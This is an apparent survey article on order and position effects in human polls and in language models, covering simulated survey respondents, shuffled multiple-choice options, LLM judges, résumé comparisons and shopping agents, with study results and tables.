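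The habit also produces an order effect. If people followed it, 58% would call Gore honest and 60% would call Clinton honest when each was asked about second, fairly close to the actual 60% and 57%. Answers that satisfy the equality therefore don't prove that a quantum process produced them, in people or in models.

However, repetition does not generally explain people's answers. It would always move the two ratings closer together, and by more when they start further apart. But the ratings of Gingrich and Dole moved apart, and the racial hostility ratings both rose. Across the human data, Zheng Wang's team found a correlation of only 0.04 between the size of the shifts and the pattern expected from repetition.

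Researchers still disagree about what the quantum models explain. Moreira and Wichert built a classical model that uses the same kind of projection and found that it performed as well as the quantum models, because the results did not depend on the distinctively quantum part of the mathematics. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, raised a different problem. For many questions, people who answer A, then B, then A again should give the same answer to A both times, but the standard quantum model makes the second answer uncertain if the order of A and B affects the answers. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this on 325 people with 12 sets of issues and reported that the results supported the quantum prediction.

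### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers now use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, often telling a model to answer as a person of a certain age, country or party. In an early test published in 2024, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues examined whether models share people's response biases. They gave nine models, including Meta's Llama 2 series and commercial models from OpenAI, survey questions altered in ways known to bias people, such as by reversing the list of answers. Every model differed from people in at least one way, for example by shifting its answers in the opposite direction or by reacting to typing errors that don't change people's answers.

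Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They put each question to nine models 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of several altered forms, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. An expanded 2026 version covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews. In the original study, all nine models chose the scale's first option more often when the order was reversed so that it came last. In the expanded version, almost all of the models leaned towards the last option, as people do in telephone surveys, although the models received the questions as written text.

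The size of the bias varied widely between models. Moving an option from first to last raised its count by 5% in one model and more than twentyfold in Llama-3.1-8B. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the same distribution of answers in both orders on 69% of the questions, and the smallest Llama model did so on none, though this measure also counts chance differences between two sets of 25 answers. Some questions also named the options in their text, which kept the original order when the list below was reversed. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence that this bias can occur than of how common it is now.

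Researchers still use small models for this work, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a large effect in one. The simulated respondents came from Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with under 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Question order also affects simulated respondents. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated answers about media use with those from a real Korean survey. The average error was 16.8 percentage points when the questions came in a fixed order and 14.8 when the order was random, so order accounted for only a small part of the error.

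*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) allows a comparison with people. It measured how much support for affordable housing depends on whether the housing would be near or far away, and varied whether the "near" or "far" question came first. The order shifted this measure by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 in people. But the human estimate was imprecise, and the true shift could be as large as about 0.24, so the models were not necessarily more sensitive than people.

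### Kang's audit

In July 2026, Kang tested the QQ equality itself on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open language model with 4 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kang used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, including the Clinton and Gore pair. Three were old pairs with the names changed, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorised the originals. The other five were new, such as one on whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

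The protocol copies the structure of a real interview. Kang asks the model the first question and reads the token probabilities of the two permitted answers. Kang then makes two copies of the conversation, one with yes recorded as the model's reply and one with no, asks the second question in each, and reads the probabilities again. For example, the model might answer yes to the first question with probability 0.9, and yes to the second with probability 0.8 after a yes and 0.3 after a no. The two answers then disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21. Kang then repeats the procedure with the questions swapped.

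For the old survey questions and their renamed versions, the model had to reply with the letter A or B. A model may choose one letter more often regardless of what it stands for, so Kang ran every pair twice, swapping the letters assigned to the answers the second time, and averaged the results.

The model failed the equality's standard on 13 of the 18 pairs. Almost all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so Kang doesn't treat this as a finding about how the model reasons. Kang had decided beforehand to call a pair "saturated" if more than half of its measured probabilities put over 99% on one answer. When the model gave its own judgment, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. For the eight pairs where it was possible, Kang also told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the original survey, and seven of those pairs were saturated.

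The assignment of letters strongly affected the results. For the Clinton and Gore pair, the difference in disagreement between the two orders was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other. For people, the absolute difference is 0.004. On four pairs, swapping the letters changed whether the model satisfied the equality.

### Why near-certainty is not a spread of opinion

A probability above 99% can reverse when only the order changes. A model computes a score for each possible answer, and the gap between the scores sets the odds. A gap of 5 in favour of yes gives yes a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 5 in favour of no gives yes a probability of 0.7%. The model computes new scores for each text it is given. A large gap means that the model strongly favours an answer given that exact text, but it does not limit how far the gap can move when the text changes.

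In one of Kang's new question pairs, the model's probability of answering yes to one question was 99 percentage points higher when that question came second than when it came first. Anyone who had seen only one order would have thought the model was sure of its answer, because the token probability did not show that the answer depended on order. Whether the confidence that models write out shows this any better is a separate question.

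A poll result of 60% means that 60 in 100 people said yes, while a token probability of 60% means that one model would say yes in about 60 of 100 repeats of the same prompt, which is randomness within a single respondent. Kang notes that sampling one model many times does not create a varied population, whereas combining different simulated people or different models could at least introduce differences between respondents. The instruction to answer as an average American further complicates the comparison. If 60% of Americans would say yes, the average person's answer is yes, and a model that followed the instruction perfectly would say yes every time.

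Averaging can hide the problem. On one old survey pair, the model said yes to both questions with an average probability of 39% in one order and 0% in the other. Kang's figures imply that the 39%, which looks like the result of a divided public, averages about 68% under one assignment of letters and 9% under the other. This pair also satisfies the QQ equality almost perfectly, because the model moved from two yeses to two noes and neither combination counts as a disagreement.

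Simulated answers often vary less than real ones, even when researchers try to predict a real survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared predictions with later survey results. For a question about how often people had walked in the past 30 days, the predicted variance was 0.02 and the observed variance was 0.13. Some predictions were close, and a few varied too much.

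Kang's pilot covers one small model, which could not use its option to reason before answering, and Kang makes no claim about others. A wider study suggests that near-certainty is common, at least among open models. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 of them pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. In about two-thirds of the pairs tested on the 19 models trained to follow instructions, the model gave one answer to the second question at least 99% probability when that question was asked alone.

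Armstrong also inserted a yes or a no as the model's first answer and measured the effect on its second. When Kang's model, one of those tested, played a survey respondent, a first yes usually made a second yes less likely, unlike in a person who repeats an answer. It made a second yes more likely in only 12% of pairs, compared with 81% when the prompt told the same model to act as a helpful assistant. An order effect measured in a simulated survey may therefore reverse when someone asks the same model for advice.

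## Tests that shuffle the answer options

Most research on option order in language models uses multiple-choice exams and asks the model each question several times, with the same options in different orders. Researchers use exams because the answer key lets them check whether a different order made the model's answers worse. A survey experiment can show only that the answers changed, since opinion questions have no right answer.

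Ok and colleagues give an example from ARC, a collection of school science questions. Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. With heat listed first, as option A, it correctly chose A. They then rotated the list so that each option appeared once in each position. The model chose A every time, so its other three answers were electrical, solar and light. When heat was lower in the list, the model still gave it 32% to 44% of the token probability, so the probabilities partly reflected the correct answer. Nearly all the rest went to whichever option came first.

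Experimenters have to compare the same questions each time, whether they count flips or measure accuracy spread. In a sample of 1,140 MMLU questions, Hanna and Feng found 41 whose correct answer was something like "all of the above", and 37 of those answers were in position D. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, score each option separately, without seeing the list. Its accuracy was 77% on questions whose correct answer was originally D, compared with at least 83% on the others, largely because "all of the above" means little on its own. Rotating the options avoids mistaking this gap for an effect of position, but it can also put "all of the above" at the top of the list, with nothing above it, so the test itself causes a few of the flips on MMLU.

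### The first findings, and letters against places

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT. For each question, they used the answer key to find the order that helped the model most and the order that hurt it most. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92% in the original order, 84% in the worst orders and 97% in the best. In abstract algebra, its score ranged from 27% to 80%. The gap between the worst and best scores is the share of questions that the model got right in some orders and wrong in others. This makes it closer to a flip rate, and not comparable with accuracy spread, which applies one rule to every question.

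Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, put every correct answer in the same position and repeated the test for each position. Llama-30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 68% on MMLU when the correct answer was always A and 41% when it was always D. It scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model ChatGPT then used, with the options in their original order, but scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo when the correct answer was always A.

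A model that prefers option A may favor the letter itself or the first position in the list. Zheng and colleagues tested these two preferences separately in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They first shuffled the letters, for example to B, D, A, C, so that a letter no longer indicated a position. The standard deviation of accuracy hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. They then removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, and the standard deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that a preference for letters was a main cause of the uneven accuracy, although some other models still clearly preferred certain positions.

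Several newer studies suggest that an option's position matters more than its label. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 numbered candidates, and their choices clustered near the top of the list even when the numbering ran backwards. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes the bias on its legal questions as "positional first and token-dependent second". In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. The models put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters, so the letters had been reducing a preference for the first position. The relative influence of position and label evidently depends on the model and the task. People asking for advice usually give their options names rather than letters, so a preference for certain positions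 is more relevant to them than a preference for certain letters.

### Size, examples, reasoning and language

Li and colleagues tested eight newer models on about 14,000 English MMLU questions, placing the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. They used four prompts: a direct request for the answer, the same request with five solved examples, a prompt with "Let's think step by step" added, and a prompt with five examples that included written reasoning. The table gives the accuracy spread in percentage points.

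| Model | Direct answer | Five examples | Step by step | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

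Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger greatly reduces position bias. Their results for the smallest and largest models support this, but the models in between do not form a trend. With direct answers, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the spread of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had five times the spread of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. Averaged over the four prompts, the spread was 20.7 points for the smallest model and between 3.8 and 8.2 for all the others, in no particular order of size. This looks more like a threshold than a gradual improvement. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a similar threshold in models answering multiple-choice questions about videos. The weakest models tended to choose early options, but among the capable ones, the more accurate models were not less biased.

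Solved examples widened the spread for some models. When the models answered directly, it rose from 8.6 to 19.8 points for Qwen3-30B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if their correct answers fall more often on some letters than on others. Showing a model a few past decisions before asking for a new one could create the same problem.

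Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the spread in six of the eight models. It made no difference to the spread in GPT-5.2 and slightly increased it in DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 was also the exception when the prompt combined examples with reasoning, and had the largest English spread of any model.

For four more languages, Li and colleagues used professional translations of MMLU, with 1,425 questions per language and the step-by-step prompt.

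| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
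| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's spread was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. With this many questions, chance could produce a spread of a point or two, but not twenty. Neither language nor model size alone easily explains the difference. DeepSeek-V4 and two of the Qwen models were nearly even in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a small spread in Chinese but one of 29.5 points in Arabic. A small spread in English is therefore weak evidence that the same model will have a small spread in another language.

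Li and colleagues also tested thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's spread. DeepSeek-V4 was already almost even, so it had little room to improve, and it was less accurate with thinking than without, possibly because it overthought easy questions. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, but on multiple-choice questions they tested thinking mode only in these two models, both from the same company.

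### Why a small spread does not mean stable answers

The spread in a model's accuracy sets a minimum for the share of its answers that changed. If accuracy differs by 20.8 points between two arrangements of the same questions, the model must have answered at least 20.8% of them differently. More answers may have changed, because new correct answers and new errors can cancel out. GPT-5.2's spread of 3.6 points in English means only that at least 3.6% of its answers changed.

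Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier example from Hanna and Feng, still changed its answer on about half of the questions when the options were reordered, even after reasoning had evened out its accuracy across positions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had nearly the same accuracy across positions without being told to reason, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but its answer still changed on 22.5% of the questions.

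Reasoning made some models more stable. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate fell from 20% to 13%, and its accuracy rose from 82% to 89%. Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate did not fall. One possible explanation for Llama's results is that reasoning weakened its consistent bias towards certain positions, but followed a different course for each option order and so still led to different answers. Some of the flips may also be random. Hanna and Feng set the temperature to zero, but they repeated identical prompts for only 100 questions from each exam, and did not repeat the rotations used to calculate the flip rates.

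Other studies also found small effects of option order on totals but larger effects on individual answers. Khan, Logesh and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave Qwen3-1.7B each question with the options in eight orders. If 7% of its answers had moved to other positions, the model would have chosen all four positions equally often, but it changed its answer at least once on 55% of the questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used questions about social stereotypes that allow the model to decline to answer. Using a single order instead of a full rotation changed the overall rate of declining by 0.21 points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model answered or declined depending only on the position of the options.

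### When the exam is too easy

A model that gets almost everything right can't often change its answer when the options are reordered, so any position bias barely affects its totals. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) measured this limit by giving four models questions from five MMLU subjects with the options in every possible order, using 24,000 calls in total. Statistical tests could detect position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Below that range, other variation obscured the bias, and above it there was too little variation to test.

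Tamba adds that every frontier model scores above that range on standard MMLU, so finding no bias there means "not measurable, not unbiased". Ok and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol's answers on MMLU differed no more often when they changed the order of the options than when they kept it. That result is therefore good evidence that the model answers those questions consistently, but little evidence about questions that are hard for it. The limits of the range depend on sample size, because a larger sample can reveal a smaller bias, but using harder questions would help more than adding easy ones.

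### Longer lists of options

Exam questions usually have four options, but someone choosing a flat or a supplier may have dozens. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested two decision models on much longer lists: Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, and Laya, a small open model. The models assigned short texts, such as requests to a voice assistant, to one of 50, 60 or 150 categories. Joy then reran 30 texts from each dataset with the categories in four other orders. The flip rates below are the share of those reorderings that changed the answer, and the accuracies come from the full datasets.

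| Number of options | Jev's accuracy | Jev's flip rate | Laya's accuracy | Laya's flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.2% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 62.5% |
| 60 | 83.3% | 5.8% | 23.8% | 76.7% |
| 150 | 91.0% | 5.8% | 23.1% | 61.7% |

Flips did not increase steadily with the number of options. Jev flipped most on the shortest list, where it was also least accurate. When Joy resent identical requests to Jev, only one answer in 60 changed on that list and none changed on the other two, so the new order caused most of Jev's flips. Each category kept its identifier when it moved, so these effects come from position. The rates are rough because the sample was only 30 texts, and the lists also differ in subject matter. Laya's documentation warns users about long lists. Jev may also be steadier than most decision models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used such models to judge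 responses and found more position bias in nearly all of the others than in Jev.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* gives more reason to worry about long lists, because the models' preference for early candidates increased with the length of the list. But many options on a long list may not matter. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had GPT-4 rank the options for each question, then removed all but its top two or three. Its accuracy usually changed little. On law questions, it was 66% with all four options and 65% with two. Most of the difficulty evidently lay in choosing between the top options.

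### Close calls and questions without an answer key

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed that a model's answer flips when the model is unsure which of its top choices is right and their positions favour one of them. In one of their examples, the question was what most items in shops are even when on sale. Both "overpriced" and "expensive" were reasonable answers, and both GPT-4 and InstructGPT changed their answers with the order. Position had the most influence when the two leading options were at opposite ends of the list, and less when they were next to each other. Ok and colleagues later found support for the role of uncertainty in 41 open models, whose flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities.

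*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* shows models the four options of a legal question without the question itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, picked the last option 45% of the time and the first only 8%. It was right in 65% of cases when the correct option came last and in 12% when it came first. This 53-point gap doesn't measure how the model answers complete questions, but it suggests how strongly position can influence a choice when the content of the options gives the model little help.

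Exam writers try to make one option clearly correct, whereas people tend to ask for advice when two options both look good. Exam questions may therefore underestimate how often shuffling the options changes a model's advice on such decisions, and overestimate it for easy ones.

For questions without an answer key, researchers can record how often a model picks the option in each position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does this for policy choices in international crises, with five options in random order. Over 29,580 answers about escalation, Claude picked the first option 22.1% of the time, where an even split would give 20%. The excess is small, but in a sample this large it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate doesn't measure how many individual decisions would change if the options were reordered.

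## Comparisons between candidates, products and answers

People who ask for advice have often narrowed the choice to two or three candidates, such as job applicants, products or drafts of a letter. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested how models handle such choices by swapping the order of résumés and of wall colours for a child's room. The résumés were for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and real estate agents. They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three small models that newer ones have since replaced.

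Yin and colleagues sorted the options into four quality tiers and confirmed that options from a higher tier tended to beat those from the tier below. They then had each model compare pairs of options from the same tier in both orders. Every model favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but the quality level at which the preference switched varied by model.

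| Model | Colour tiers in which the first option had the advantage | Résumé tiers in which the first option had the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Best two of four | Best one of four |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Best one | Best one |
| Llama 3 8B | Best three | Best two |

An average over all four tiers would hide much of this, because opposite preferences partly cancel out. With three options, the models again favoured the first option in the better tiers and generally a later one, sometimes the middle, in the worse tiers. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle colour every time in the second-worst tier. Llama 3 8B split its choices evenly between the first and last colours in the second-best tier and never chose the middle one.

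Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare options with an implicit standard learned in training. Options above the standard would look better than they are, which would favour the first option, and options below it would look worse. They acknowledge that this does not readily explain the preference for the middle option.

Yin and colleagues deliberately used close options, so these results don't show how often order changes a model's choice in general. For colours, they kept only pairs in which neither colour won consistently. On those pairs, each model chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature zero.

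### Robust preferences, fragile preferences and indifference

A model that always picks the first of two colours may have no preference between them, so position only breaks a tie. Alternatively, it may prefer one colour but pick the other whenever the other comes first, so the order makes it choose the option it considers worse. At temperature zero the two cases look identical, since each colour wins half of the comparisons.

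To tell them apart, Yin and colleagues repeated the comparisons many times at a temperature of 1, where a model's choices vary, presenting the options in each order equally often. They classified each preference by how often the favoured option won at the two temperatures.

| Type | Wins at temperature 0 | Wins at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | Nearly always | More than half the time |
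| Fragile preference | About half the time | More than half the time |
| Indifference | About half the time | Half the time |

In one worked example, a model scores option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, then adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero, the model always picks the first option, because A then beats B by 5.2 to 5.1, or B beats A by 5.3 to 5. Testing both orders therefore gives each option one win, even though the model scores B higher before the bonus.

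Now suppose that a temperature of 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first option, with every amount equally likely. When A is first, it wins unless the amount is below −0.1, so it wins 62.5% of the time. When B is first, it wins unless the amount is below −0.3, so it wins 87.5% of the time. Over both orders, B wins (37.5% + 87.5%) / 2 = 62.5% of the time, which reveals a fragile preference for B.

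If the model instead valued both options at 5, it would be indifferent between them. Whichever came first would win 75% of the time, and each would win half of the choices overall. If B were worth 5.3, its lead over A would be larger than the bonus, so the model would show a robust preference for B, choosing it in both orders at temperature zero.

In the experiment, the models had a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve pairs (one pair per model and tier) at a temperature of 1. Order had therefore been overriding preferences on those eight pairs, not just breaking ties. In one résumé comparison, the model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one résumé as the other.

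Indifference is hard to establish with this test, because distinguishing a 51% preference from an even split takes a very large number of repeats. The test also measures only the model's preferences. Nobody can say which of two similar wall colours is better, so a fragile preference shows that a model is inconsistent, but not that its advice was bad by any outside standard.

### Conflicting results on current models

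Lech Mazur (April 2026) introduced a benchmark in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compare them again in the other order. The median model reversed its choice in 45% of the pairs where it picked a winner, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the worst at 66%.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that position bias "has almost disappeared" from the LLM judges of 2026. Its position test used 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Each judge received every question twice with the answers in the same order and once with them swapped. For five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the prompt did. The difference was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024. All eight decision models still showed position bias,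 with differences of up to 24 in 100.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The flip rate was 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four releases of MiniMax's M2 series. More accurate judges flipped much less often (a correlation of −0.957). Newer releases were not always steadier, and the newest MiniMax model had the highest flip rate in its series.

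Random variation explains little of the gap between Mazur's results and the October ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least repeatable of the five 2026 judges, changed 9.3% of its verdicts on this set when given the same prompt again. Even counting such random changes, none of the five flipped on more than about 15% of pairs.

A better explanation is how similar the options are. Two light edits of one story usually differ much less than two separate answers to a question. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 LLM judges and found that position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on length.

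Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured how the closeness of two texts affects individual models' flip rates. They had six small models compare pairs in both orders, using 200 texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. The table shows flip rates on the readability texts for the quarter of pairs that the teachers' judgments placed closest together and the quarter they placed furthest apart.

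| Judge | Flip rate on the closest pairs | Flip rate on the furthest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% | 8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% |

Brocai and Becker argue that even a good judge should be inconsistent on close pairs. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and predicts the winner from the gap between two strengths:

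probability that the stronger text wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The stronger text has a 52% chance of winning when the gap is 0.1 and a 95% chance when the gap is 3.

These judges' inconsistent verdicts favoured one position over the other, whereas coin flips would favour each equally often. On the readability texts, 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts favoured the first text, compared with only 3% on the student essays. Its flip rates were 20% and 27% respectively, so it must have picked the first text about 59% of the time on the readability texts and 37% on the essays. The average of the two is 48%, which would make the model look almost unbiased.

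Such cancelling could explain why some studies find that models favour the first position and others the last. It can't explain why Mazur's flip rates are much higher than those in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, because both sets of rates count changes to individual verdicts.

The treatment of ties may explain part of the difference. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models to rank four applications that were identical except for the applicant's name or a detail such as a hobby. The prompt allowed ties, and the models tied the applications every time. When a model has to pick a winner from such a group, it may have only position to base the choice on. Mazur's headline rate is also a share of decisive pairs only, and would probably be lower as a share of all pairs.

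The wording of the prompt is a weaker explanation. The October judges were instructed to ignore the order of the answers, and the LLM judges also wrote a short explanation. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o received the same prompt and still showed a large bias, as did decision models given the same instruction. Newer models may follow this instruction better.

The two sets of results also come from different models, and GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6.1 Sol. Testing the same models on both kinds of pair with the same prompt would show how much each factor matters. Until then, Mazur's results are the better guide for choosing between two versions of the same letter, and the October results are the better guide for comparing two clearly different answers.

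### Hiring recommendations

Researchers can also create pairs of candidates in which one is better by an outside standard. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) did this for 14 jobs in India. For each job, they used a language model to write a résumé that met every requirement. They made weaker versions by removing required qualifications, such as experience with databases, and stronger ones by adding qualifications that the employer preferred but did not require. Fifteen experts reviewed the résumés, and their average agreement with the intended order was 81%.

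Four open models then compared pairs of résumés in both orders and could declare a tie. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that these two models were more likely to choose the weaker candidate in that order, although some of the remaining answers could have been ties.

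When the models chose one of four candidates, the strongest candidate was still the most likely to win. Its chances were highest when it was listed last and fell as it moved towards the top. The same was true when the lists were built by adding preferred qualifications. Under the pattern that Yin and colleagues found in older models, such well-qualified candidates should have benefited from being listed first.

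*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* reports that most models substantially favoured whichever candidate the prompt listed first. Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller bias in the same direction when they asked models to rank four applications of varying quality in hiring, lending and medical triage. Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average, equivalent to moving up one place in about one in nine rankings.

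That shift is small, but Vohra and Ravikiran found it comparable to or larger than any demographic effect they measured by changing applicants' names. In the older models that Yin and colleagues tested, position had much more influence than gender. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time. When a man and a woman competed, it chose the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time.

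If an employer lists applicants in a new random order each time, the advantage of a favoured position goes to different people, but if the software always sorts by surname or application date, the same applicants benefit whenever the employer compares that group. Models differ in which position they favour, so an applicant cannot know whether being listed first will help.

### Shopping agents

Human shoppers pay more attention to some places on a page than others, so position is already valuable to online sellers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested whether position also matters to AI agents that buy on someone's behalf. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The agents saw a screenshot of the page and chose one product. To separate the effect of position from the effects of price, ratings and labels, they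 varied all four at random across 500 pages for each of eight product categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines.

If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose the product in each position 12.5% of the time. The estimates from Allouah and colleagues imply very different shares for the most and least favoured positions.

| Agent's model | Most favoured place | Share | Least favoured place | Share |
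|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. A seller who moved a product from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without making it less attractive to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move would offset a price increase of only about 17%.

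The agents still favoured certain positions when they received the products as a plain text list instead of a web page. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's sales could change even if the shop stayed the same.

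Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, studied a simpler choice between two products with the same price, ratings and specifications. In most trials, one product also carried a marketing claim, such as a recommendation by experts. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the claims had little influence on its choice. Each product appeared in each position equally often, so these figures reflect a lean toward the first position rather than toward a particular product.

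Buecheler and colleagues also tested pairs of products without any marketing claims. At equal prices, every model chose the first product almost every time. They then measured how much more expensive the first product could be before the model chose it only half the time. This premium was at most 3.2% for the models most sensitive to price, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and Amazon's Nova Micro.

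A premium of 3.2% is much smaller than the doubling of price that Allouah and colleagues estimated. The models and the number of products differ, and so does the difficulty of the choice. When two products are alike in everything except price, the cheaper one is obviously the better buy. Choosing from a page of real products involves trade-offs between brand, rating and price, so position can have more influence on the result.

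### Tie-breaks and worse choices

The price experiment helps separate harmless tie-breaking from choosing a worse option. A model that always picks the first of two identical products at the same price costs the buyer nothing, and one that switches to the second when it is about 3% cheaper can cost the buyer only a little. A model that still picks the first product when it costs 80% more recommends a plainly worse deal.

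Small differences in quality are easier for models to miss. In another test by Allouah and colleagues, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than seven otherwise identical ones. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. The results don't show how many of these mistakes were due to the product's position.

When a pair has an answer key, as in LLMBar, a judge that changes its choice after the order is swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders. The newest MiniMax judge changed its choice on 14.7% of pairs, so at least 7% of its verdicts across both orders were wrong.

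Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs matter little when the goal is to rank many items. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of all pairs of readability texts, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking matched the teachers' almost as well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Each text is compared with many others in both orders, so the effect of position largely averages out. Across the six judges and two datasets, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted ranking accuracy well, but consistency on the closest pairs did not.

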